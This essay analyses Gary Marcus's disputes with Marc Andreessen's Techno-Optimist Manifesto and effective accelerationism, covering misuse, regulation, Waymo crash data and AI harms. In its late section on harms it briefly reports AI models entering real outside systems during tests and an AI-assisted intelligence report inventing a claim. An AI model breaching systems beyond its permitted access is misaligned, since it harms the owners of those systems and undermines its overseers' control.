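# Gary Marcus's criticism of Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism and effective accelerationism

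## Andreessen's manifesto, effective accelerationism and Gary Marcus

On 16 October 2023, the American investor Marc Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website. The essay argues for faster technological development, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Andreessen calls its outlook techno-optimism, the view that technology and free markets drive nearly all human progress and that people should speed both up. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected on X (formerly Twitter). He returned to the subject in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, where he also attacked effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Marcus does not oppose AI and has founded AI companies himself. He disagrees with Andreessen about whether the technology can turn out well without regulation.

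### Andreessen and the manifesto

Andreessen first became known as a programmer. In 1993, while a computer science student at the University of Illinois, he co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He then co-founded Netscape, which produced the first commercial browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in technology companies. He also writes essays that people in the industry read closely. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* calls him "a public intellectual of sorts" and counts three of his essays as seminal. The latest of the three, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared in June 2023, four months before the manifesto.

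The manifesto is about 5,200 words long, much of it in short paragraphs that begin "We believe". Andreessen lists people to read instead of citing sources. Despite the slogans, the manifesto's argument is fairly orderly.

Andreessen starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has, and then decays. He recognizes only three sources of growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and technology. He argues that only technology can last, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources have physical and political limits. Like economists, he measures technological progress by productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given inputs. This part of his argument is close to textbook economics, in which better technology is also what sustains growth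 in income per person over the long run.

Andreessen's case for markets draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the information needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. No central planner can collect it, but prices convey it to whoever needs it, and firms that serve their customers badly lose them. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it creates, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". The estimate covers only how the gains are divided between innovators and everyone else, and leaves out harms to outsiders, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses a cloned voice.

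Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a term he borrows from the British philosopher Nick Land. Better technology lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend, and entrepreneurs compete for that money with new products and better technology. He thinks this cycle can go on forever and speeds up as it goes, because each advance helps produce the next. In his view, the cycle most needs intelligence and energy, and AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver", is a way to make more intelligence. He wants intelligence and energy to increase each other until physical goods cost as little as pencils, and he thinks the human population could then grow to 50 billion or more. He therefore advocates accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also argues that slowing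 AI down leads to deaths, which he describes as "a form of murder".

A reader could accept that technology produces growth and still want to hold some technologies back, so the last step needs another premise, which Andreessen supplies early in the essay. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". If he is right, even the harms of AI are a reason to build more of it. But the seven examples he gives there (starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty) all long predate modern technology. Later he addresses a few problems that technology created. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes and friendly fire, and he offers nuclear power as a source of energy without carbon emissions. He does not consider harms that arrive before anyone can invent a remedy, and his argument gives no reason to speed up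 in those cases.

Parts of the essay are less extreme than its reputation. Andreessen wants the wealth from markets to pay for basic research, welfare programs and national defense, and he sets out no legislative program for AI. He also denies being a utopian and calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Few critics believed either claim, and *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects both. Technology executives such as Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase praised the essay. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in it and agreed with 84% of them, but he did not support accelerating AI, because of the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Andreessen's firm has not disowned the essay, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode from October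 2023 in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answer listeners' questions about it.

### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto widely publicized ideas that had been circulating on Twitter for more than a year. In May 2022 an account named Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced "effective accelerationism" there and invited others to join. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some users welcomed the idea, several asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword. The same month Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors, including @bayeslord, published a newsletter on the idea. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, was behind the Jezos account.

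"Effective accelerationism" combines the names of two older movements, effective altruism and accelerationism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Accelerationism goes back to Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a force that is remaking society by itself and can overcome its own limits by speeding up. The e/acc founders kept effective altruism's ambition to do good on the largest scale but called for faster AI development instead of caution.

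Unlike ordinary opponents of regulation, the founders of effective accelerationism rest their case on physics, starting with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of the origin of life. Roughly, England proposed that matter with energy flowing through it tends to arrange itself in ways that spread the energy out, and that living things are very good at this. The founders read the theory as showing that the universe moves toward greater entropy (disorder) and that life contributes to this, with a civilization contributing more as it uses more energy. They measure a civilization's progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they command, and they expect most of the progress to come from artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable and flexible as a human mind. The weak point is the move from physics to ethics, because even if England is right about how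 life began, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to use more energy.

The practical program of e/acc does not depend on its claims about physics. Proponents want companies to develop and release AI without restrictions, and oppose regulation. Most of them think the risk of human extinction from AI is negligible. They add that if the risk were not negligible, many AI systems competing on a free market would be safer than systems under government control. They call people who disagree "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

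Andreessen openly associated himself with the movement by putting "e/acc" in his social media profile, and he explicitly professes "accelerationism" in the manifesto. The essay ends with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The first two names are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, and the list also includes Land. Journalists noticed the connection immediately. A 404 Media article linked the manifesto to the common e/acc claim that technology is just a tool. It argued that businesses, governments and users should decide together how to use a tool, whereas Andreessen would leave the decision to markets.

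The manifesto and e/acc differ over who acceleration should benefit. Andreessen defends it as good for people. He writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that humans will always be "the masters of technology". The founders of e/acc care about conscious life in general, including machines, and Ellen Huet of Bloomberg found it "deeply unsettling" that Verdon's thinking allows for AI to replace humans as the dominant species. The manifesto contains neither e/acc's argument from entropy nor the phrase "effective accelerationism", although Andreessen does want to multiply energy use a thousandfold. Objections to e/acc's cosmic goals therefore don't apply to Andreessen. Marcus mostly sets those goals aside and objects to speed without regulation, a criticism that applies to both the manifesto and e/acc.

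### Gary Marcus

Marcus, who was born in Baltimore in 1970, came to AI from the study of how children learn language. In his doctoral work at MIT, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, he asked why children say "breaked" and "goed". Children who make these errors seem to be applying a rule too widely, and Marcus used the errors to investigate what mental rules are. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, could not explain human thought unless they were combined with the older idea that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all leading AI. Marcus now makes a related criticism of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that they approximate the way people use language without understanding it, and so make bizarre errors that nobody can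 predict.

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. He co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in December 2016, and he ran Uber's AI efforts for a few months. In 2019 he and the roboticist Rodney Brooks started Robust.AI, which makes software for robots. "AI has been good to me," he writes near the start of *Taming Silicon Valley*. "I want it to be good for everybody." *AI in the Crosshairs*, a Free Beacon review that quotes this passage, accepted that Marcus means well but found much of the book one-sided and short of support.

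His political work on AI began in earnest in 2023. In March he signed an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May he testified before the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and argued that existing laws did not cover AI well enough. *Taming Silicon Valley* goes further, with eight proposals for AI policy. They include data rights, several layers of oversight and tax reform, according to the summary on Leigh Bureau's page for the book.

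Marcus is neither an accelerationist nor a doomer, the two groups into which accounts of the AI debate often sort people. The groups disagree about whether very powerful AI will save humanity or destroy it, but both tend to expect it soon, and Marcus did not. When he signed the open letter, his main worry was mediocre, unreliable AI in use everywhere. In 2024, Fortune published an excerpt from the book as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*. In it, he wrote that nobody was close to artificial general intelligence and dismissed the idea that AI was about to kill everyone. He suspected technology companies of encouraging that fear because it makes their products look more powerful than they are. He bases his case for regulation on harms that weak, unreliable systems can already cause, such as misinformation and fraud, so accepting it doesn't require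 believing in superintelligence.

His low opinion of the technology has since become much harder to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude, and a computer checked the proof. Marcus promoted posts by a commentator who falsely claimed to have refuted it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Marcus had passed a "crackpot claim" on to his followers. The episode weakens Marcus's credibility as a judge of what AI can do much more than it weakens his argument for regulation, because more capable systems can also do more damage.

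### Marcus's responses to Andreessen and his allies

Marcus's direct answers to Andreessen are short, and some of his later contributions to the same dispute are aimed at other people. In his blog post *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he replies to the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks. Lonsdale had argued against regulation in an interview, which Sacks shared on X, on the grounds that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Both men are political allies of Andreessen. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* lists Lonsdale and a16z among the backers of Leading the Future, a fund that spends money on elections to support the AI industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund would side with Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", on regulation. Marcus's post is still a reply to Lonsdale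 and Sacks, not to the manifesto.

- October 2023, by the 20th: Marcus replies to the manifesto on X and calls himself a techno-optimist too. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, quotes the post.
- 17 September 2024: MIT Press publishes *Taming Silicon Valley*. Marcus names Andreessen and criticizes the manifesto's list of enemies, then attacks e/acc as a movement.
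- 17 September 2026: Marcus publishes the blog post against Lonsdale and Sacks.
- 29 September 2026: in an interview, PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he speaks about AI companies that police themselves, on the day that technology executives met President Trump.
- 5 October 2026: he predicts that AI will cost lives and calls the White House's safety frameworks insufficient, as reported by Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

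## What the manifesto says about its critics, and Marcus's objections

Marcus makes three complaints that can be checked against what Andreessen and his allies wrote. He says Andreessen treats people who point out risks as enemies. He compares the manifesto's list of enemies to Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations, and he says accelerationists have never seriously asked what happens if AI falls into the wrong hands.

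### Marcus's post on X

In the October 2023 X post that Jones quotes, Marcus wrote, "I am a techno-optimist, too." He added that people can be optimistic about technology in the long run without ignoring its risks. For him, optimism means recognizing the risks and working on them so that the promised benefits arrive, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy."

The post, only a few sentences long, argues that technology can turn out well but does not do so automatically, and that nobody can fix a fault that nobody has noticed. Anyone who wants the good outcome therefore has reason to welcome people who look for faults, just as an aircraft maker that hopes to sell more planes has reason to welcome crash investigators.

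In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noah Smith separates the belief that there is much useful technology left to discover from the belief that new technology will make the world better. He expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but thinks armies will be the main users. Marcus holds the second belief on the condition that people work on the risks. Andreessen often writes as if there were no condition, as when he says that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Yet he closes the manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that everyone is responsible for it, which is also Marcus's starting point. Andreessen put it even more plainly to the policy writer James Pethokoukis in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, saying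 "All new technologies bring risks" and describing technologists and the things they build as "deeply flawed".

The remaining dispute is over how to treat people who raise alarms. Andreessen's best argument is that false alarms do a lot of harm. His main target is the Precautionary Principle, which he takes to mean that a technology must be proved harmless before anyone may introduce it. No technology can meet that standard, so the rule would block them all. He blames it for the failure to build nuclear power plants across the United States and thinks the same fear now threatens AI. If he is right, some critics do more damage than the faults they warn about, and an optimist has good reason to oppose them.

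Marcus draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power, that carelessness slows a technology down. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, he warns that a rushed AI product that caused "massive mayhem" could turn the public against AI and set it back by a decade or more, and he suggests that something similar happened to nuclear energy. The two explanations are compatible, since an accident can frighten people and regulators can then overreact.

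But Andreessen's complaint about the Precautionary Principle does not justify the rest of his list, which includes "trust and safety" and "risk management". Neither requires proof that a product is harmless. Trust and safety teams remove fraud and abuse from products already on sale, and a bank's risk managers help it decide which risks to take. When Andreessen told Pethokoukis that people should move forward and "mitigate the risks", he was describing risk management. Marcus is right on this point, because Andreessen condemns work that his own position requires.

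Andreessen could have argued for speed without doing so. A day after the manifesto appeared, Sam Altman told a conference that laboratory work cannot establish whether AI is safe and that public use has to play a part. Jones thought that Altman and Andreessen often differed little in substance, but Altman's remarks caused far less outcry.

### The list of enemies and the McCarthy comparison

Other readers also thought the list was a mistake. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped after describing what AI could do instead of adding "a literal enemies list".

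Andreessen lists the manifesto's enemies in a section called "The Enemy". He begins it with "We have enemies" and then says that these are bad ideas, "not bad people". He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under twelve names. Several come from business and environmental policy, such as "sustainability", "stakeholder capitalism" and "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies. Others, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", are common in arguments about AI. He says the campaign is based on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism".

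Andreessen then lists his enemies, including stagnation, bureaucracy, monopolies and experts in "the ivory tower", in a dozen paragraphs that begin "Our enemy is". He calls the people who believe the zombie ideas "captured". He thinks they suffer from resentment and offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

Marcus discusses the list in a passage on ad hominem arguments. He recalls that McCarthy accused many people of being Communists in the 1950s, often with little or no evidence. Some Communists did work in the United States, but McCarthy also ruined innocent people. Marcus calls Andreessen's list "McCarthy-like" and says Andreessen made sure to include a "whistle call against Communism", the phrase "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

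That phrase comes from a much earlier section, not from the list. It appears in a sentence about how growth has continued for centuries despite its opponents. A better quotation for Marcus would have been "derived from Communism," which does appear in "The Enemy" and applies to ideas that people hold today, possibly including AI safety and ethics. Andreessen never explains which of the twelve come from Communism, or how. Risk management seems unlikely to be one of them, since banks and insurers practice it to protect their profits. The comparison has some force here, because Andreessen, like McCarthy, alleges a link to Communism without giving evidence.

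Unlike McCarthy, who accused individuals and as a senator could summon them to hearings, Andreessen names no living opponent in the manifesto and does not ask for anyone to be punished. He ends the section by inviting his opponents to join him: "The water is warm." Not every reader objected to the list. Pethokoukis wrote that he had yet to find "a sentence or even a word" in the manifesto that he disagreed with, though he was hardly neutral, since Andreessen had endorsed his book.

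Andreessen has not always kept to the distinction between people and ideas. In his earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called concern about AI risk a "cult" and said that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He told Pethokoukis that the groups behind the demoralization campaign were the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians and some company executives. He traced their outlook to communism and Fabianism, the British movement for gradual socialism.

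In the interview, Andreessen also gives his best defense of putting so many things on one list. He believes they belong to a single worldview, which the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "unconstrained vision" and whose adherents expect planners to remake society. As evidence, he says he can predict nearly all of a person's politics from their opinion of nuclear power. Political opinions do tend to cluster, but that does not make any of them wrong or show where they came from. Marcus does not fit the theory neatly, because he has founded AI companies and wants the technology to succeed but also wants the government to regulate it.

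The remark in Marcus's book that most resembles McCarthyism is by the investor Mike Solana, and the comparison suits him much better than it suits Andreessen. Five weeks after the manifesto, Solana wrote about a member of OpenAI's board, "I am not saying [so and so] is a CCP asset… but…" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He was insinuating that a particular person was disloyal, as McCarthy did. Marcus says that Solana "followed suit", but the only connection he offers is that Solana's remark came after the manifesto. Marcus then remarks that there is no limit to how low some people will go "for a buck", which is also an attack on motives without evidence.

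### Whether accelerationists have an answer to misuse

Marcus's broadest charge is that the entire accelerationist movement "has been an intellectual failure". He says it has not seriously addressed even basic questions, such as what would happen if sufficiently advanced technology got into the wrong hands. He also says he has yet to hear accelerationists offer a well-conceived plan for making AI turn out well for people.

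Andreessen had discussed misuse fifteen months before Marcus's book came out. a16z published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, and Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, put its length at nearly 7,000 words. Most of the essay deals with five fears about AI, and Andreessen rejects four of them:

- **AI will kill everyone.** He calls this a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and it has no goals. He adds that those who predict it offer no hypothesis that anyone could test.
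- **AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation.** He accepts that every platform needs some restrictions, but he thinks that any system for removing the worst content leads to endless demands for more censorship.
- **AI will take all the jobs.** He relies on the cycle that the manifesto later calls the techno-capital machine, and says that making the new products creates new jobs.
- **AI will make inequality much worse.** He expects the opposite, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible.

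He agrees with the fifth, that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He does not think a ban could prevent this, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and only a totalitarian government could stop them. Instead, he relies partly on existing law. Hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal. If someone finds one, he would ban it. He also wants people to use AI for defense. He suggests countering fake videos, for example, with cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is genuine, and he wants similar efforts against cyberattacks, biological weapons and terrorism.

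Andreessen (2023) ends *Why AI Will Save the World* with a short plan. He argues that big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without any protection from competition. To deal with misuse, he asks governments to work with the private sector on defenses in "each area of potential risk". Accelerationists have therefore addressed the question of risk, although their answers leave a good deal open.

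Andreessen relies on existing law to deal with misuse, but prosecution works best against people who can be caught and who fear punishment, and it would be little comfort after someone had released a dangerous virus. Marcus points out that nobody can trace who is producing misinformation with open-source software. A good deal of political misinformation is also legal in the United States, because the First Amendment protects much false speech. Andreessen's answer therefore does not cover one of the harms that worry Marcus most. Andreessen's remarks on censorship suggest that he would not want it to, because he is more afraid of the people who would decide what counts as misinformation.

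Defensive AI is a better answer, but it depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. That may be realistic in computer security, where a company can use AI to find and fix its own flaws before attackers exploit them. It is harder in biology, because a virus can spread around the world faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. Andreessen gives no reason to expect defenders to win in every field. His plan also requires people to work out in advance what attackers might do, which is again a form of risk management.

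Andreessen's answer on human extinction is weaker. He writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," because it is not alive. A chess program is not alive either, but it reliably steers the game toward checkmate. People who worry about misaligned AI fear that a much more capable system could steer toward a result nobody wanted, which would require neither life nor malice. This gap in the essay does little to support Marcus's criticism, since Marcus also dismissed talk of imminent extinction in 2024.

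In early 2024 Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos), the founder of e/acc, also debated misuse in public with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. The contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's recording, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, shows about fifteen minutes on whether society should ban any technology at all and more than half an hour on institutions and regulation. It also includes chapters on open-source designs for F-16 fighter jets and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* treats the Verdon of the debate as a distinct character, "the Good Jezos".

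Before that, in September 2023, Verdon, @bayeslord and other e/acc supporters held a live discussion on X with a critic who expects AI to destroy humanity. In Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), the critic summarizes their position: they doubted that superintelligence would end in disaster because that would break the rule that speeding up technology is always the best bet. The two sides disagree about whether this rule holds for machines more intelligent than people, and past technologies cannot settle that question.

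These debates also bear on a complaint that Marcus quotes from Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker champion whom he mistakenly calls Liz. Boeree writes that she was excited about e/acc at first because she considers optimism extremely important. She lost faith when its leaders set out to "attack and misrepresent perceived 'enemies' for clout" and avoided engaging with counterarguments "in any reasonable way". The few long debates show that the leaders did not avoid every argument, but they do not refute her complaint, which is mainly about how the leaders behaved.

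In Topol's interview *Liv Boeree*, Boeree credits capitalism with her comfortable life, and she is not hostile to technology. She worries that chatbots could help terrorists make a pathogen, but she also fears a government that decides what people may read, and she admits she does not know how to avoid both. Her argument about speed is more careful than Marcus's. She says more competition would be good if it were trivially easy to make powerful AI do what people want, because the benefits would arrive sooner. But if it is difficult, competition pushes companies to cut back on safety testing to avoid falling behind. To answer her, an accelerationist would have to show that the problem is easy or that companies will solve it while racing each other.

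Marcus demands a plan, but Andreessen believes that central planning fails and that "change only happens on the margin", so he would not expect anyone to produce a good one for the coming decades. His June essay nevertheless gave governments a large role in building defenses against misuse. He did not say who would pay for those defenses or what should happen if they were not ready in time, and the manifesto does not mention the governments' role. Someone who had read only the manifesto could easily conclude, as Marcus did, that Andreessen had no answer to misuse.

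The texts support the complaint in Marcus's post, but only a small part of the comparison with McCarthy. His charge about misuse is unfair because he writes as if the accelerationists had no answers, when he could fairly have called their answers thin.

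## Harms from AI and the cost of delay

Andreessen could admit that his answers on misuse are thin and still argue for speed if faster AI saves more lives than misuse takes. He argues in the manifesto that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Axios quotes his example of medicine, which he thinks is still "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* also lists pandemics, car crashes and friendly fire among his examples.

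### The "murder" argument

The first of the two sentences is about the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits people lose when a technology arrives later. Economists have long made the same point about drug regulators, who have a reason to be too cautious. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and newspapers write about them. Holding back a good drug for two years may lead to more deaths, but nobody can say which of those people the drug would have saved. This argument is serious, and it does not depend on superintelligence because it applies to any useful technology.

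The argument doesn't support the accusation of "murder". Murderers intend to kill, while people who support a safety rule want to prevent deaths, even if they misjudge its effect. The accusation would also apply to a company that released a dangerous system too early. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end", and whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in science and medicine.

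How much a rule would delay useful AI depends on the rule. A ban on cloned voices in phone calls would not delay cancer drugs, but a pause in training the largest models could slow every use of them. Marcus signed a letter supporting such a pause in March 2023. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger against the pause than against rules for particular products.

### Driverless cars

Road safety is a good test because about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and researchers can compare human and automated driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their record with police data on human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most and for unreported injury crashes. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused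 death or serious injury (55 fewer).

If regulators had kept the cars off the road and people had driven those miles themselves, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes. The actual increase would have been somewhat smaller, since robotaxis drive some miles empty and some passengers would have taken a bus. The effect on deaths is harder to assess because Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, which implies only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

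Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result for an earlier period. Their *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and 81% lower for injury crashes. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

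Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after three cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. No one was injured. By Andreessen's reasoning, the ban causes deaths, but Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its figures cannot show whether the cars are safer there. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes data from older miles a less certain guide to the safety of today's cars.

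Marcus misjudged driverless cars. He wrote in *Taming Silicon Valley* that investors had put more than $100 billion into them and that they were "still in prototype phases", too unreliable for worldwide use. Worldwide use is still far off, but Waymo's cars were already past the prototype stage when he wrote this. They had been carrying the public in Phoenix for four years, and Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

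But self-driving cars were not developed in the unregulated market that Andreessen prefers, either. California has required companies testing them to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government has since 2021. Both safety comparisons use those reports. Companies do not have to publish their mileage, though, and only Waymo does, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. The best evidence that faster AI development saves lives therefore depends partly on mandatory crash reporting, and there would be more of it if companies also had to publish their mileage.

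### How Marcus argues that AI does harm

Marcus thinks the industry plays down harm in two ways, and he gives an example of each in the book. In late 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that language models had been widely available for four years and that "no one can exhibit victims of their hypothesized dangerousness". Marcus calls this a fallacy, because something that has not happened yet can still happen. LeCun's evidence was also weak because far fewer people had used language models before ChatGPT came out that November, so a lack of known victims was little evidence of what would happen with hundreds of millions of users.

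The other example is Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, who told a World Economic Forum audience in May 2023 that governments should wait for "at least a little bit of harm" before regulating, and suggested a thousand dollars' worth as a test. His reason was that lawmakers who act before they know what goes wrong may write rules against the wrong thing. Waiting is sensible when the first harm is small and repairable, but it is a poor policy for an engineered virus, where the first case could be a disaster.

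Marcus likens such statements to cigarette makers' denials that smoking causes cancer. But the cigarette makers were disputing a large body of research, as Marcus says. LeCun and Schwarz spoke before there was much evidence of harm, so they could have been complacent without being dishonest.

Marcus's main example of a harm that did occur is a set of phone calls in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters heard an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urging them to stay home. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered the calls, said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The calls prove that one person can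 now cheaply imitate a politician, and they easily pass Schwarz's test. But nobody has shown that they kept many people from voting.

Marcus calls generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, "the machine guns (or nukes) of disinformation". In the Free Beacon review, Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute objects that Marcus offers little evidence that AI fakes are worse than the distortions people have always produced. This is a fair criticism of the book, in which Marcus quotes a newspaper report that AI was spreading fake news. The report shows that there was more fake news, but not that more people believed it. It does count against LeCun, who had also written that language models would not help anyone craft or spread misinformation, but it does not show the damage to democracy that Marcus fears.

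### Marcus's list of harms

In October 2026, Marcus weighed the harms of generative AI against its benefits in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). The harms he named were fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission, and a wave of hacking that month. He conceded that job losses had been milder than some expected. On the benefits, he cited an economist who thought many had failed to appear, and mentioned friends who liked AI for coding. He concluded that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment.

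Marcus's comparison looks easy because he gives one side a long list and the other a few sentences. He doesn't estimate how many people each harm affects or how badly. His verdict also covers only generative AI, and he has complained in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that people credit generative AI with the successes of other kinds of AI. The distinction is fair, but Andreessen's claim is about AI in general, so any answer to him should count the crashes that Waymo's cars avoided.

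His handling of a series of outages in November 2026 was worse. Within five days, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide, and Chase bank's systems broke down. Marcus (2026), in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, said in his headline that AI "appears to be partly responsible". He relied partly on Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who had passed on the theory of an unnamed contact in the industry. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Chase blamed software bugs, and that Microsoft ruled out AI agents. The FAA blamed a flood of data that destabilized old equipment, and was still looking for the root cause. Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and had "the same intuition" as Mullin's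 contact. He may turn out to be right about one of the outages, but an intuition does not justify the headline.

He has stronger examples. In 2026, AI models from several leading companies entered real outside systems during tests. In September, Marcus (2026), in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, passed on the journalist Katie Bo Lillis's reporting that the American military had rushed to intercept a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. The AI had made this up, and the mistake "almost started a war". Marcus had warned the Senate in 2023 that false information from AI could cause an accidental war. This case supports him better than the outages do, because he named the danger in advance and it came from the unreliability he has criticized for years.

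### Extinction and rapid progress

Marcus still rejects the most extreme fear about AI, that it will kill everyone. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He does not think machines are superintelligent yet or trying to take over. Even if both were true, he argues, someone would still have to explain how machines could kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation.

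It is reasonable to ask someone who claims that AI will kill everyone by 2030 to explain how, but the lack of an explanation is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger altogether. A beginner playing a chess champion should expect to lose, even though he cannot say which moves will beat him. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also justify a great deal of caution, even though it would not be extinction.

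In 2024 Marcus treated talk of AI doom largely as a sales technique. He now accepts that at least some people at the AI companies sincerely believe it, and he finds it terrifying that they continue their work anyway. He still thinks such talk makes the companies richer, because investors hear that the technology is powerful and put in more money. He wants people to focus on the harms AI is already causing.

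His forecasts of slow progress have done him more damage. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, traces the phrase "hitting a wall" to an essay Marcus published in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Lovely argues that such forecasts fail because each method of improving AI eventually reaches its limits, but by then researchers have moved on to the next. For example, when making models bigger brought smaller gains in 2024, companies began training them to reason through problems step by step.

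Marcus called the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not think the success would carry over to much else. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue computer, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 without changing much outside chess. He says that a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof but that medicine has no such checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, sees the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

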